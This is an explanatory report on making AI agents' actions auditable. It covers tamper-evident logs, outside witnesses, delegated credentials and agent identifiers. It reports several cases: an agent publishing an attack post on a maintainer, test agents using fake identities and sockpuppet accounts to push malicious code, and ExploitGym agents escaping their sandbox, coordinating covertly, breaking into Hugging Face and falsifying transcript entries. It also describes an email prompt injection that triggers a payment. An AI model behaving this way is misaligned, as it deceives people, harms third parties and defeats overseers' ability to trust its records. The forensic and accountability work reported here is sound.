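Schneier and Kelsey state two limits of the method. After a break-in, the intruder can make the computer write false entries with valid codes, so only the earlier entries are trustworthy. Cryptography can't prevent deletion either, and preventing it requires a medium that can't be erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They also point out that the scheme is unnecessary if the recording computer has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one, because it can send each entry there at once. An agent that calls a model over the internet usually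 has such a connection, so for many deployers, immediately copying each entry to another computer may be the better choice.

Forward integrity depends on the recording computer being trustworthy until someone breaks into it. But the association controls its computer from the first day and could secretly keep a copy of $A_0$. Crosby and Wallach instead treat whoever keeps the log as untrusted from the beginning, which is closer to the tenant's position. The association itself still has reason to want forward integrity, because it needs protection from intruders and from an agent that can run commands on the computer where the agent's log is stored.

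### Entries that nobody wrote, and entries that were false

If the harness never logged the blocked draft, the chain would still run unbroken from the account query to the reworded letter. The signatures would be valid and the witness would hold the right hash, because these methods protect only the entries the software wrote.

Financial auditors check separately whether the recorded events happened and whether the record includes every event. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies this distinction to agents and argues that an auditor has to test completeness against a record that the agent does not write. Even then, the auditor cannot detect an event that is missing from both records.

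*Hearsay* (2026) describes how such a comparison can work. A separate process, outside the harness's control, logs every request that the harness sends to the model and every reply. A program then compares this ledger with the harness's record, treating anything missing from the record as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication or a rewrite. The program has to allow for text that the harness legitimately adds. Just giving a reader the ledger did not improve the reader's answers, which is a good reason to automate the comparison. In the rent case, the comparison would expose a blocked draft missing from the record, because the model wrote the draft in a reply, which the ledger would contain.

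Numbering the entries also helps reveal alteration, but less effectively. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating systems of several agents, numbers the entries separately for each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. A missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers, but numbering can't reveal an action on a channel that nobody records.

An investigator can expose a false entry only if another record contradicts it. In an invented case from Zhao, a firm says that a person approves every external email. Its policy requires a permission from a separate server before the agent sends an attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's name and the mail system's log shows delivery, but the server's log contains no permission for it. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim fails, even if the agent's log is intact. For another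 email, the investigator cannot reach a verdict because the firm lost the relevant hour of the server's log while moving it to new storage.

Some false entries have nothing to contradict them. If the harness logs that the approval screen displayed the rent account when it didn't, the clerk may be the only person who knows otherwise. Similarly, the ledger in *Hearsay* can prove that an agent wrote a sentence but not that the sentence was true.

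| Technique | Altered entry | Deleted entry | Entry never written | Entry false when written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain held only by the deployer | Unless the culprit rebuilds the chain | Unless the culprit rebuilds or shortens the chain | No | No |
| Signed chain | Unless the culprit has the key | Unless the culprit has the key or removes the end | No | No |
| Key replaced after each entry | If it predates the break-in | If it predates the break-in | No | No |
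| Outside witness | If the witness already held the hash | If the witness already held the hash and count | No | No |
| Another party's record | If that record covers the action | If that record covers the action | If that record covers the action | If the two records conflict |

### What protection costs, and how well it works in tests

Aegis, the tool-call gateway from Nian and colleagues, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, and more than 23.1 milliseconds in one call in a hundred. Hashing and signing account for only part of this delay, which also includes extracting the request, sending it to the gateway and checking it against the rules. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would be unlikely to notice the delay.

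Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured the recording separately in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their recorder stores what the agent proposed, which rules applied, who approved the action, what ran, what changed, and where the agent's data, software and instructions came from. It also stores the prompt that the approver saw, which the clerk needs. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid logging it. The judge would therefore have to infer from the agent's actions why it reworded the letter.

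In one experiment, researchers added one layer of protection at a time and recorded 10,000 artificial events with each version. They then tampered with entries at ten positions in the log.

| Version | Median time per entry (microseconds) | Bytes per entry | Edits detected | Conflicting versions detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| Structured entries | 6.0 | 476 | 0% | 0% |
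| With hash chain | 48.2 | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With hashes on a public blockchain | 47.6 | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The full system tested by Bindschaedler and colleagues took about 48 microseconds per entry, about 27 microseconds more than a plain log. They say the system "adds" 48 microseconds, but that is the total. Even the total is tiny compared with the time a tool call takes. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder prepared a blockchain transaction after every hundredth entry. A live system could do this in the background. Storage rose by 88%, mostly because the entries were more detailed.

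The detection rates overstate the protection against a culprit who can recalculate hashes. The chain caught 90% of the edits, missing only the one to the final entry, which had no later entry to expose it. That means the simulated culprit changed entries without recalculating the hashes that followed. A culprit who rebuilt the chain would have escaped detection every time. The Merkle tree's 100% rate also depends on keeping the original hashes where the culprit can't reach them.

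### A public blockchain or a simple witness

A public blockchain is a record that many computers maintain jointly, so that no single operator can rewrite it. The recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder* groups log entries into batches and publishes one 32-byte hash per batch on such a blockchain. With batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that protecting 100,000 entries would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one entry per second, an entry could be rewritten for up to 100 seconds before its batch's hash is published. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. The estimates combine measurements on a test network with assumed fees, and actual fees fluctuate.

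At these prices, the choice depends mainly on trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they considered, only a blockchain works without the parties agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. They didn't test it against a timestamp service or a simple witness, and they concede that these may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have already agreed on an auditor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which also proposes blockchain anchoring, says that timestamp services and other shared logs may provide similar protection under different assumptions about trust.

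The tenant only needs a witness that she and a judge would believe. A housing regulator or an established timestamp company could fill that role even though she never agreed on a witness with the association, so she doesn't need a blockchain.

A blockchain doesn't remove the need for trusted institutions either. Someone still has to establish which published hashes belong to the association's log, and the recorder relies on a notice from its operator for this. The association could also delay publishing a hash while it edited the entries, and someone would have to be watching to notice the delay. A witness scheduled to receive a hash every hour already monitors for this.

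A single witness may lose its data, close down or side with the housing association. Two or three unrelated witnesses would reduce these risks at little cost, and seem a better choice for the association than a blockchain. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies' agents deal with each other across borders and the companies can't agree on a witness.

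## Linking an action to an agent and to the people behind it

Even if the housing association hands over a complete log and its witness confirms that nobody has changed it, the tenant may still not know whom to hold responsible. The entry for the letter might show only that an account called "rents-service" sent it. Tracing the letter to a person takes several links, each of which depends on a different record.

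| From | To | Record that would establish the link |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | One run of the agent | A run number in both the harness's log and the mailing company's |
| The run | The model and its configuration | The model version, standing instructions, tools and rules in force that day |
| The run | The credential it used | The key or token that the mailing company accepted |
| The credential | The deployer | The mailing company's customer records |
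| The run | The person who asked | The clerk's login and her request |
| The letter | The person who approved it | The clerk's approval of this particular text |

An auditor needs all of these links to meet the condition Nian and colleagues call responsibility attribution. The mailing company has to know which customer to bill, so the link to the deployer is usually the strongest. The link to the clerk is usually the weakest, because the company can send a letter without knowing her name.

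### How shared logins break the links

A credential is what a program presents to prove that it may use a service. The simplest kind is an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a service receiving such a key can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program.

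Suppose an association's AI agent, its nightly billing program and a script from its IT team all send letters through one service account (a login meant for programs) at a mailing company. The company's log would show that the association sent 300 letters on Tuesday, but not which program sent each one. Even if only the agent used the account, the log wouldn't show which of six clerks had started the run.

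The association could instead let the agent use the clerk's access. When she signs in, the rent system issues a token, a temporary credential that stands in for her password, and the harness uses it. The rent system then logs that the clerk opened the tenant's account at 10:42, although she never looked at it. This is worse for her than the service account, which at least doesn't name the wrong person. If she truthfully told a judge that she hadn't seen the account, the log would appear to contradict her.

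The link between an action and the person behind it can also break when one agent passes work to another. The second agent may receive only a summary of the task and a credential that identifies the software but not the person it is acting for. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for requests that carry a valid credential but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider such a request more dangerous than one with no credential, because it passes every formal check.

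Surapani and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Strata, which sells identity software. Only 28% of the organisations surveyed could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Surapani and colleagues infer that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. That seems too strong, since an organisation that could trace actions in nine environments out of ten would also fall outside the 28%.

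### Credentials that name both the person and the agent

A delegated credential can fix most of this problem by naming both the agent and the person it acts for. The harness would exchange the clerk's login for a new token identifying the rents agent, the run number and the clerk. The rent system could then correctly log that the agent opened the account on the clerk's behalf.

The credential can also limit what the agent may do. If $S_0$ is the set of actions that the clerk authorised, and $S_k$ the set open to the $k$-th agent in a chain, a sound system guarantees that

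$$S_0 \supseteq S_1 \supseteq \dots \supseteq S_n$$

No agent can then pass on more authority than it received. The clerk might authorise the main agent to send letters about overdue accounts until five o'clock, and the main agent might permit a letter-writing agent to send one letter to one tenant. Some tokens, such as macaroons and Biscuits, let a holder add such restrictions before passing the token on.

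To make the chain itself verifiable, the agents can sign it. Surapani and colleagues describe a protocol called Human Delegation Provenance, which in the rent case would work roughly as follows:

1. The clerk's request creates a record of what she authorised, tied to that session.
2. The main agent adds a signed entry when it delegates the letter to the second agent.
3. The second agent adds its own signed entry when it takes up the task.
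4. An investigator with the right public key and the session's identifier checks the whole chain, without having to contact the association's systems.

The investigator would learn that the agent wrote the letter under the clerk's authority, but not whether she intended what it said. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone used a key from proof that a person understood and intended the particular result. Cryptography can provide only the first. The clerk asked the agent to deal with overdue accounts, and the model's interpretation of that request produced a letter threatening the loss of a home. More signatures wouldn't prove that she intended the threat, though her approval of the exact text would be better evidence.

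A valid chain can also lead to the wrong person. In one example from the review, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent, which pays. The service that makes the payment receives a valid credential. The user authorised the run, but the email's author caused the payment, and an investigator would need the transcript to discover this.

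These methods are also unevenly developed. Surapani and colleagues find that tracing works fairly well within one organisation but fails across organisations, because each verifies only its own part of the chain. They rate the tokens designed for chains of agents as between a concept and a prototype. With the permission systems that large cloud companies already offer, the service at the end of the chain receives the agent's identity but not what the human delegated.

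### Identifiers that outsiders can see

Delegated credentials help the companies that process a request, but the tenant never sees them. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which let the other parties to an interaction know that an AI agent is involved and possibly which one. The identifier could be a line in the header of a request to another program, or a reference number printed on the tenant's letter.

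An identifier can point to an agent card, a file that might list the underlying model and its test results, the agent's tools and permitted goals, and the user, developer and deployer. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a regulator receives reports of an agent running financial scams. If the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can match it to a card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

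Someone who wants to hide an agent can leave out its identifier or copy another agent's. Cryptographic proof of origin would make copying harder, and a service could reject requests without an acceptable identifier. This rule would be harder to enforce against an agent using an ordinary account through a web browser, because the service might mistake it for a person. Agents can also start other agents, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no way to tell when one had done so.

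Putting the clerk's name on every letter could expose her to harassment for a mistake that wasn't mainly hers. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting access to identifying information, for example by requiring a compelling need or a third party's approval. The tenant's reference number could therefore identify the association, and a court could obtain the clerk's name if it mattered.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

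The attack on Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 is a good test of how much outsiders can establish when an agent has no such identifier. Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. An agent named MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, submitted code to the project through GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. Shambaugh rejected the code. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires human involvement in new contributions and that he had reserved this task for beginners to learn on.

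The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh, and later published an apology. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then published an article that attributed invented quotations to him. It took the article down and later admitted that AI had produced the quotations.

Nobody claimed the agent at first, so Shambaugh asked for help analysing its public activity. Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the data from GitHub, and Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

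The pattern is strong evidence that software was running the account, since hardly anyone could keep up that pace for two and a half days. It is little help in determining whether someone ordered the attack, because the public trace would have been the same whether or not the deployer had given a single instruction in the seventh hour.

Shambaugh also asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. To prove ownership, the owner would send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This method can link a person to an agent without revealing a name, though it proves only that the person controls the account.

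The deployer came forward anonymously in a post on the agent's blog. Shambaugh reports that, by the deployer's account, the agent was a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The deployer told it to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work, then supervised it with very short messages. When the agent reported comments from other people, the deployer usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the deployer told the agent to "act more professional".

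The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The denial also includes the words "I did tell it what to say", apparently with a "not" missing. Few people would read that as a confession, but it shows that an unsworn statement from an unknown author is weak evidence.

The deployer also published the agent's configuration file, which describes its personality. The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and contains an instruction not to stand down when it is right, but no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the deployer didn't know when the line about not standing down was added.

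| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of regular activity | Software ran the account | Whether the deployer sent an instruction before or during that time |
| Long posts in quick succession, in a typical AI style and with factual errors | A model wrote the attack | Who, if anyone, asked for it |
| The deployer's denial | Loose supervision | Whether it is true, since the deployer has reason to play down their part |
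| The configuration file, with matching text in posts by the deployer and the agent | A combative personality could have led to the attack | Whether the file is genuine, and who wrote which lines |
| The agent's comment that guidance came only afterwards | No earlier order | Whether to believe an agent that also claimed to have deployed itself |
| The apology, and no further attacks | The deployer wasn't running a trolling campaign | Whether the deployer ordered this one attack |
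| Six more days of operation after the attack | The deployer was careless, or content with the result | Who started it |

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the deployer ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. These are the target's own estimates, but they seem reasonable. Within the 75%, he thought the most likely explanation was a mixture of lines from the deployer and edits by the agent. He also argued that the degree of autonomy matters little to future victims, because personalised harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. He is right about the general danger, but the degree of autonomy greatly affects how much blame this deployer deserves.

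A transcript of the session, including the deployer's messages, or a dated history of the configuration file would address the question much more directly. Shambaugh had neither, and no activity logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub. Even if the deployer had released a transcript, nobody could have ruled out that they had edited it first, because no outside party held its hash.

The model providers might have been able to help, but the deployer had switched between models from several companies, so none of them had complete information. Chan and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a user might combine systems from different companies into one agent, that each system might seem too minor to justify monitoring, and that a malicious person could combine systems this way to avoid detection.

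The arrangement may have hidden less than the deployer thought. If OpenClaw resends the history with each request, as Codex does, the company whose model wrote the attack would have received much of the session up to that point, possibly including any order for the attack. But an investigator would have to identify that company and reach it before it deleted the data.

An agent identifier would have led Shambaugh to the deployer much sooner, though it wouldn't have revealed whether the deployer gave an order. He found some clues to the deployer's location and demographic group, but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so a public record would survive.

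### When the deployer holds the record

Five months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was the deployer in a similar incident. It was testing whether agents could solve two hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

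In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities. It then used these identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces part of the technical report. When a member of the public warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it from one GitHub account. It then posted from a second account, claiming to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would look unconnected.

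An outsider with only the GitHub data could have taken these accounts, both run by one agent, for two people who agreed. The outsider could also have taken several agents for one, because one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents found and used them. The agent also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI could match the public activity to particular runs because it held the transcripts, which it searched with automated scanning and expert review.

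AISI could also answer the question left open in Shambaugh's case. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, or told it not to contact real people. In several runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

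Willison thought the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions, a view that puts most of the responsibility on the deployer. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour, but points out that in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The configuration therefore explains much of the behaviour, but probably not all of it. An investigator needs the configuration as well as the instructions, because people can contribute to an action that none of them requested.

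The transcripts didn't show clearly what the agent believed, and AISI calls the evidence mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged GitHub to be "genuinely real", but the agent apparently still thought the developers were part of the test.

Outsiders also have to rely on AISI's account of its own mistake. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI declined interview requests. AISI plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but was still working out the review's scope when it published its account. The account still seems credible, partly because it includes details that embarrass AISI, such as the mistaken task descriptions and the lack of live monitoring designed for the test.

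### Finding the responsible agent and step

Even with a full transcript, investigators may struggle to find where a run went wrong if several agents worked on it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this automatically. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

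The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The logs already showed which agent had done what, so the hard part was working out which action caused the failure. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) did better by having a model propose a correction to a step and predict what would have followed. It found the right step in 47% of failures in automatically generated systems, but only 29% in hand-built ones. At those rates, investigators could use an automated verdict to decide where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for blaming anyone.

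The benchmark also addresses a narrower question than the tenant's. In her case, the decisive step is probably the misread credit, because correcting it would have prevented the letter. But the letter also wouldn't have gone out if the clerk had seen the account on her screen, or if whoever wrote the rules had anticipated the reworded threat. Finding the agent's first mistake doesn't determine how much responsibility belongs to the people who could have stopped the letter.

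## Reconstructing an incident: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and left far more text than anyone could read. The tenant's dispute, by contrast, concerns one agent and one letter, and a judge could read the whole transcript in an afternoon. Investigators on both sides of the attack have published what their records showed, so readers can compare OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's.

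Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, with no internet access beyond a server that supplied software packages. Some agents found ways to leave messages for one another on that server and to reach the internet through it. They then took over an exposed test environment at a third company and used it as a base for breaking into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and says they had opened five customer datasets, apparently connected with this kind of benchmark, and some data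 about search queries.

*Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), dated 16 July, reported that a swarm of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the company did not yet know which model they ran on. Meanwhile, OpenAI's internal investigation had found Hugging Face credentials that needed revoking. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this is how OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible.

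### Two reconstructions of the same attack

Hugging Face released a technical timeline of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the exposed test environment while they were stopping the intrusion. They matched the commands in those logs to entries in Hugging Face's platform logs, and used an AI model to decipher most of the commands that the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, shows a total of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters.

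Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They worked from OpenAI's data, including about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board that OpenAI had extracted from the package server. The transcripts contained the full chain of thought, which an ordinary deployer often can't get. The relevant part of the server held about 20 million entries, about 1.2 million of which began with a prefix the agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of files. Wijk and colleagues reassembled about 6,000 files and identified about 63,000 other messages. Including the entries they could not sort, they put the total at more than 70,000 messages.

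| | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Main records | Logs from the agents' base, matched to Hugging Face's platform logs | Transcripts and message board, supplied by OpenAI |
| Size | 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters | About 1,300 transcripts, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Agents' reasoning | Inferred from their actions | Written out in the transcripts |
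| Model that helped to read the records | GLM-5.2, on Hugging Face's own computers | GPT-5.6 Sol, supplied by OpenAI |

The totals measure different things, so they can't confirm each other, but the dates can. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the number of actions for each day. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions (44% of the total), and traffic on the message board peaked the same day. The transcripts also support Hugging Face's statement that the agents lost access on 13 July.

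Hugging Face lists 3,779 actions for 9 July, the first day, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents obtained working Hugging Face credentials only on 10 July and first read files from its server early on 11 July. Most of the first day's actions were therefore probably preparation in the exposed test environment. The total of 17,613 includes them, so it overstates the number of actions against Hugging Face. It may also omit some actions, because the company recovered only some of the logs.

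The two accounts also differ on how many agents acted and why. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent" throughout, probably because the company couldn't tell how many agents were sending commands through the one base. Hugging Face inferred that the aim was to steal the test's solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked.

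### Testing for missing data

The way OpenAI selected transcripts limited what the investigators could learn from them. OpenAI first provided about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was reasonable for studying the attack, but it could not reliably show what share of the agents took part, because it left out those that stayed away. OpenAI later added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for the message board's address. This search could still miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, or one whose transcript had lost the passage containing the address.

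Wijk and colleagues tested the collection by comparing it with the board:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files.
2. For each message, they looked through the transcripts for the action that had written it.
3. They used the share they could trace to estimate how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered.

The investigators concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had collected were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, some of which arose when the system reset an agent's working environment, and some transcripts appeared to end early. Allowing for this, the investigators believed they had records of a bit over 90% of the activity.

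A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that they had traced exactly 90 of the 100 messages. The standard error, which measures how much such a share typically varies from one random sample to another, would be

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times (1 - 0.9)}{100}} = 0.03$$

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side gives the usual 95% confidence interval:

$$0.90 \pm 1.96 \times 0.03 \approx 0.84 \text{ to } 0.96$$

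The board has about 63,000 messages, so the origins of about 2,600 to 10,000 of them could be missing from the transcripts. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for shares near 0% or 100%, gives a slightly lower range for the share of messages whose origins are in the transcripts, 83% to 94%. Tracing 400 messages instead of 100 would halve the margin of error. That margin hardly depends on the size of the board, so a random sample can test a very large record with modest effort.

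A high share doesn't guarantee that the record includes the most important messages. If one particular message had set off the attack, a sample of 100 messages would have had about a 1 in 630 chance of including it. The gaps also may not be random. Some resulted from resets of the agents' environments, and some agents were trying to cause such resets, so the missing passages could be more incriminating than the rest.

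The test also can't detect messages that agents deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, because it starts from the messages that were still there. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no successful attempt. They consider significant alteration unlikely but can't rule it out, partly because OpenAI says that agents had gained administrator access to the cluster running the server by 19 July. If an outside witness had been receiving regular hashes of the board, the investigators could have checked directly for alterations.

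The agents also had other ways to communicate. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the package server. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate consistent with what they saw but did not investigate it carefully. Some agents shared files through outside services, including Hugging Face's own datasets, though transcript scans suggest this was a small minority of the communication.

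The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions. Without these, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an agent decided to join the attack before or after another agent asked it to. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the times for every action with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues devised a way to estimate them, and OpenAI gave them the exact times of 20 tool calls to check the estimates against. They call the method reasonably well validated but warn that the times in their charts may be slightly wrong.

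Twenty is a small number for such a check. Suppose all 20 estimates had been close to the exact times, and that the 20 were a random selection. The largest error rate $p$ that would still give such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.14$$

Up to about one estimate in seven could therefore still be badly wrong. That uncertainty hardly affects a chart of activity by the hour, but it could matter in a dispute over which of two agents acted first. Sharif's proposed log format requires a timestamp on every entry, which would have avoided the problem.

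### Falsified entries, and why the victim's records matter

Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, or about 90 of them. A transcript is good evidence of which tool calls an agent made unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Because some agents falsified entries, investigators need a second source for any entry that an important conclusion depends on, even in the other transcripts.

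All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler or larger falsification and found none. This is only partly reassuring, since a search is most likely to find obvious cases. They acknowledge that a sufficiently successful falsification might leave no sign in the transcript, but they give two reasons to doubt that this happened. They would expect to have seen attempts of intermediate skill as well, and no messages on the board reported such a success. The first reason is fairly convincing for agents that were learning by trial and error. The second is weaker because they did not search the board thoroughly for such messages.

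Hash chains and signatures would not have exposed these entries, but a record from another party could. If a transcript showed an agent doing something harmless at the moment Hugging Face's log showed that agent's credential opening a private file, an investigator would know one of the records was wrong. Comparing the transcripts with Hugging Face's platform logs action by action would be a stronger test than either side could run alone.

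Hugging Face's list of actions came mainly from logs in the exposed test environment, though, where the agents had administrator access and could have changed them. Only actions that also appear in Hugging Face's platform logs have a second source. The agents also gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's internal clusters, so any logs stored only there were at risk too.

A third record came from a security company that had no part in the incident. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by the company in SC Media, explains that the agents stored tools and stolen files in public repositories on Hugging Face. The company's automated monitoring listed 544 objects in two of these repositories and retrieved 510. The uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes, or about 8% of the 108-hour attack. The first came at 17:01 on 11 July, about an hour after an agent first ran its own code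 on Hugging Face's systems, by Wijk and colleagues' estimate. The company has an interest in promoting its monitoring, but Hugging Face had also sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where other researchers with a subscription can check them.

None of these outside records covers what the agents did inside OpenAI's own network. Investigators depend on OpenAI for that, just as the tenant depends on the housing association to learn about the blocked draft. The tenant has one independent record, her bank statement, which would show the £620 payment. Most people on whom an agent acts will have at best a record like hers, not logs like Hugging Face's.

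### Handing the reading to AI agents

Wijk and colleagues had six days, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens (about 1.5 million words), and about 65 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed agents of their own. The agents looked for patterns and selected passages for the human investigators to read. The work used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free and eventually raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

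The agents' analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, was hard to follow, and often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but short passages from a transcript or the board were difficult to interpret without a lot of context. They say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

Some errors took a while to find. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators themselves initially thought "PHASEONE", which appears throughout the board, was a stage in a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Cotra told The New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express republished, that they discovered important features of how the agents had organised themselves only on their last day.

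The analysis also tended to favour the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent-sounding description. The agent that analysed this transcript did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. A second analysing agent then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" and Greenblatt calls the agents "a little bit sloppy".

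The analysing model may also have misled the investigators on purpose. It was GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying but aren't confident they would have. Credulity seems enough to explain the errors they describe. Still, investigators would be better off using a model that had no part in the incident.

For its first analysis, Hugging Face gave a log of more than 17,000 events to AI agents and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models on their developers' servers, but the safety filters blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to another company. OpenAI's filters also blocked Wijk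 and colleagues, and OpenAI had to switch the filters off. If a developer were less willing to help, an investigator would need a model they could run themselves.

Some of the published figures depend more on the AI analysis than others. The number of entries on the board is close to a mechanical count. The estimate that about 60% of messages on the afternoon of 11 July concerned Hugging Face depends on an AI classifier that sorted them by topic. Wijk and colleagues found this classifier so unreliable at separating two of the categories that they combined the two in one chart.

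A measured error rate would help readers judge such figures. Investigators could add passages with known contents to the transcripts and count how many the agents find. They could also have people and an unrelated model classify the same random sample, then examine the disagreements. The investigators had little time for these checks. Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

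### What OpenAI let the investigators see and publish

OpenAI set or agreed to several limits on the investigation.

| Limit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Events from 26 June to 13 July only | Excluded the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems |
| Seven agreed questions | Excluded how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation had worked |
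| Six days, all at OpenAI's offices | Left little time to check the AI analysis |
| Data on request | Prevented the investigators from searching OpenAI's systems themselves |
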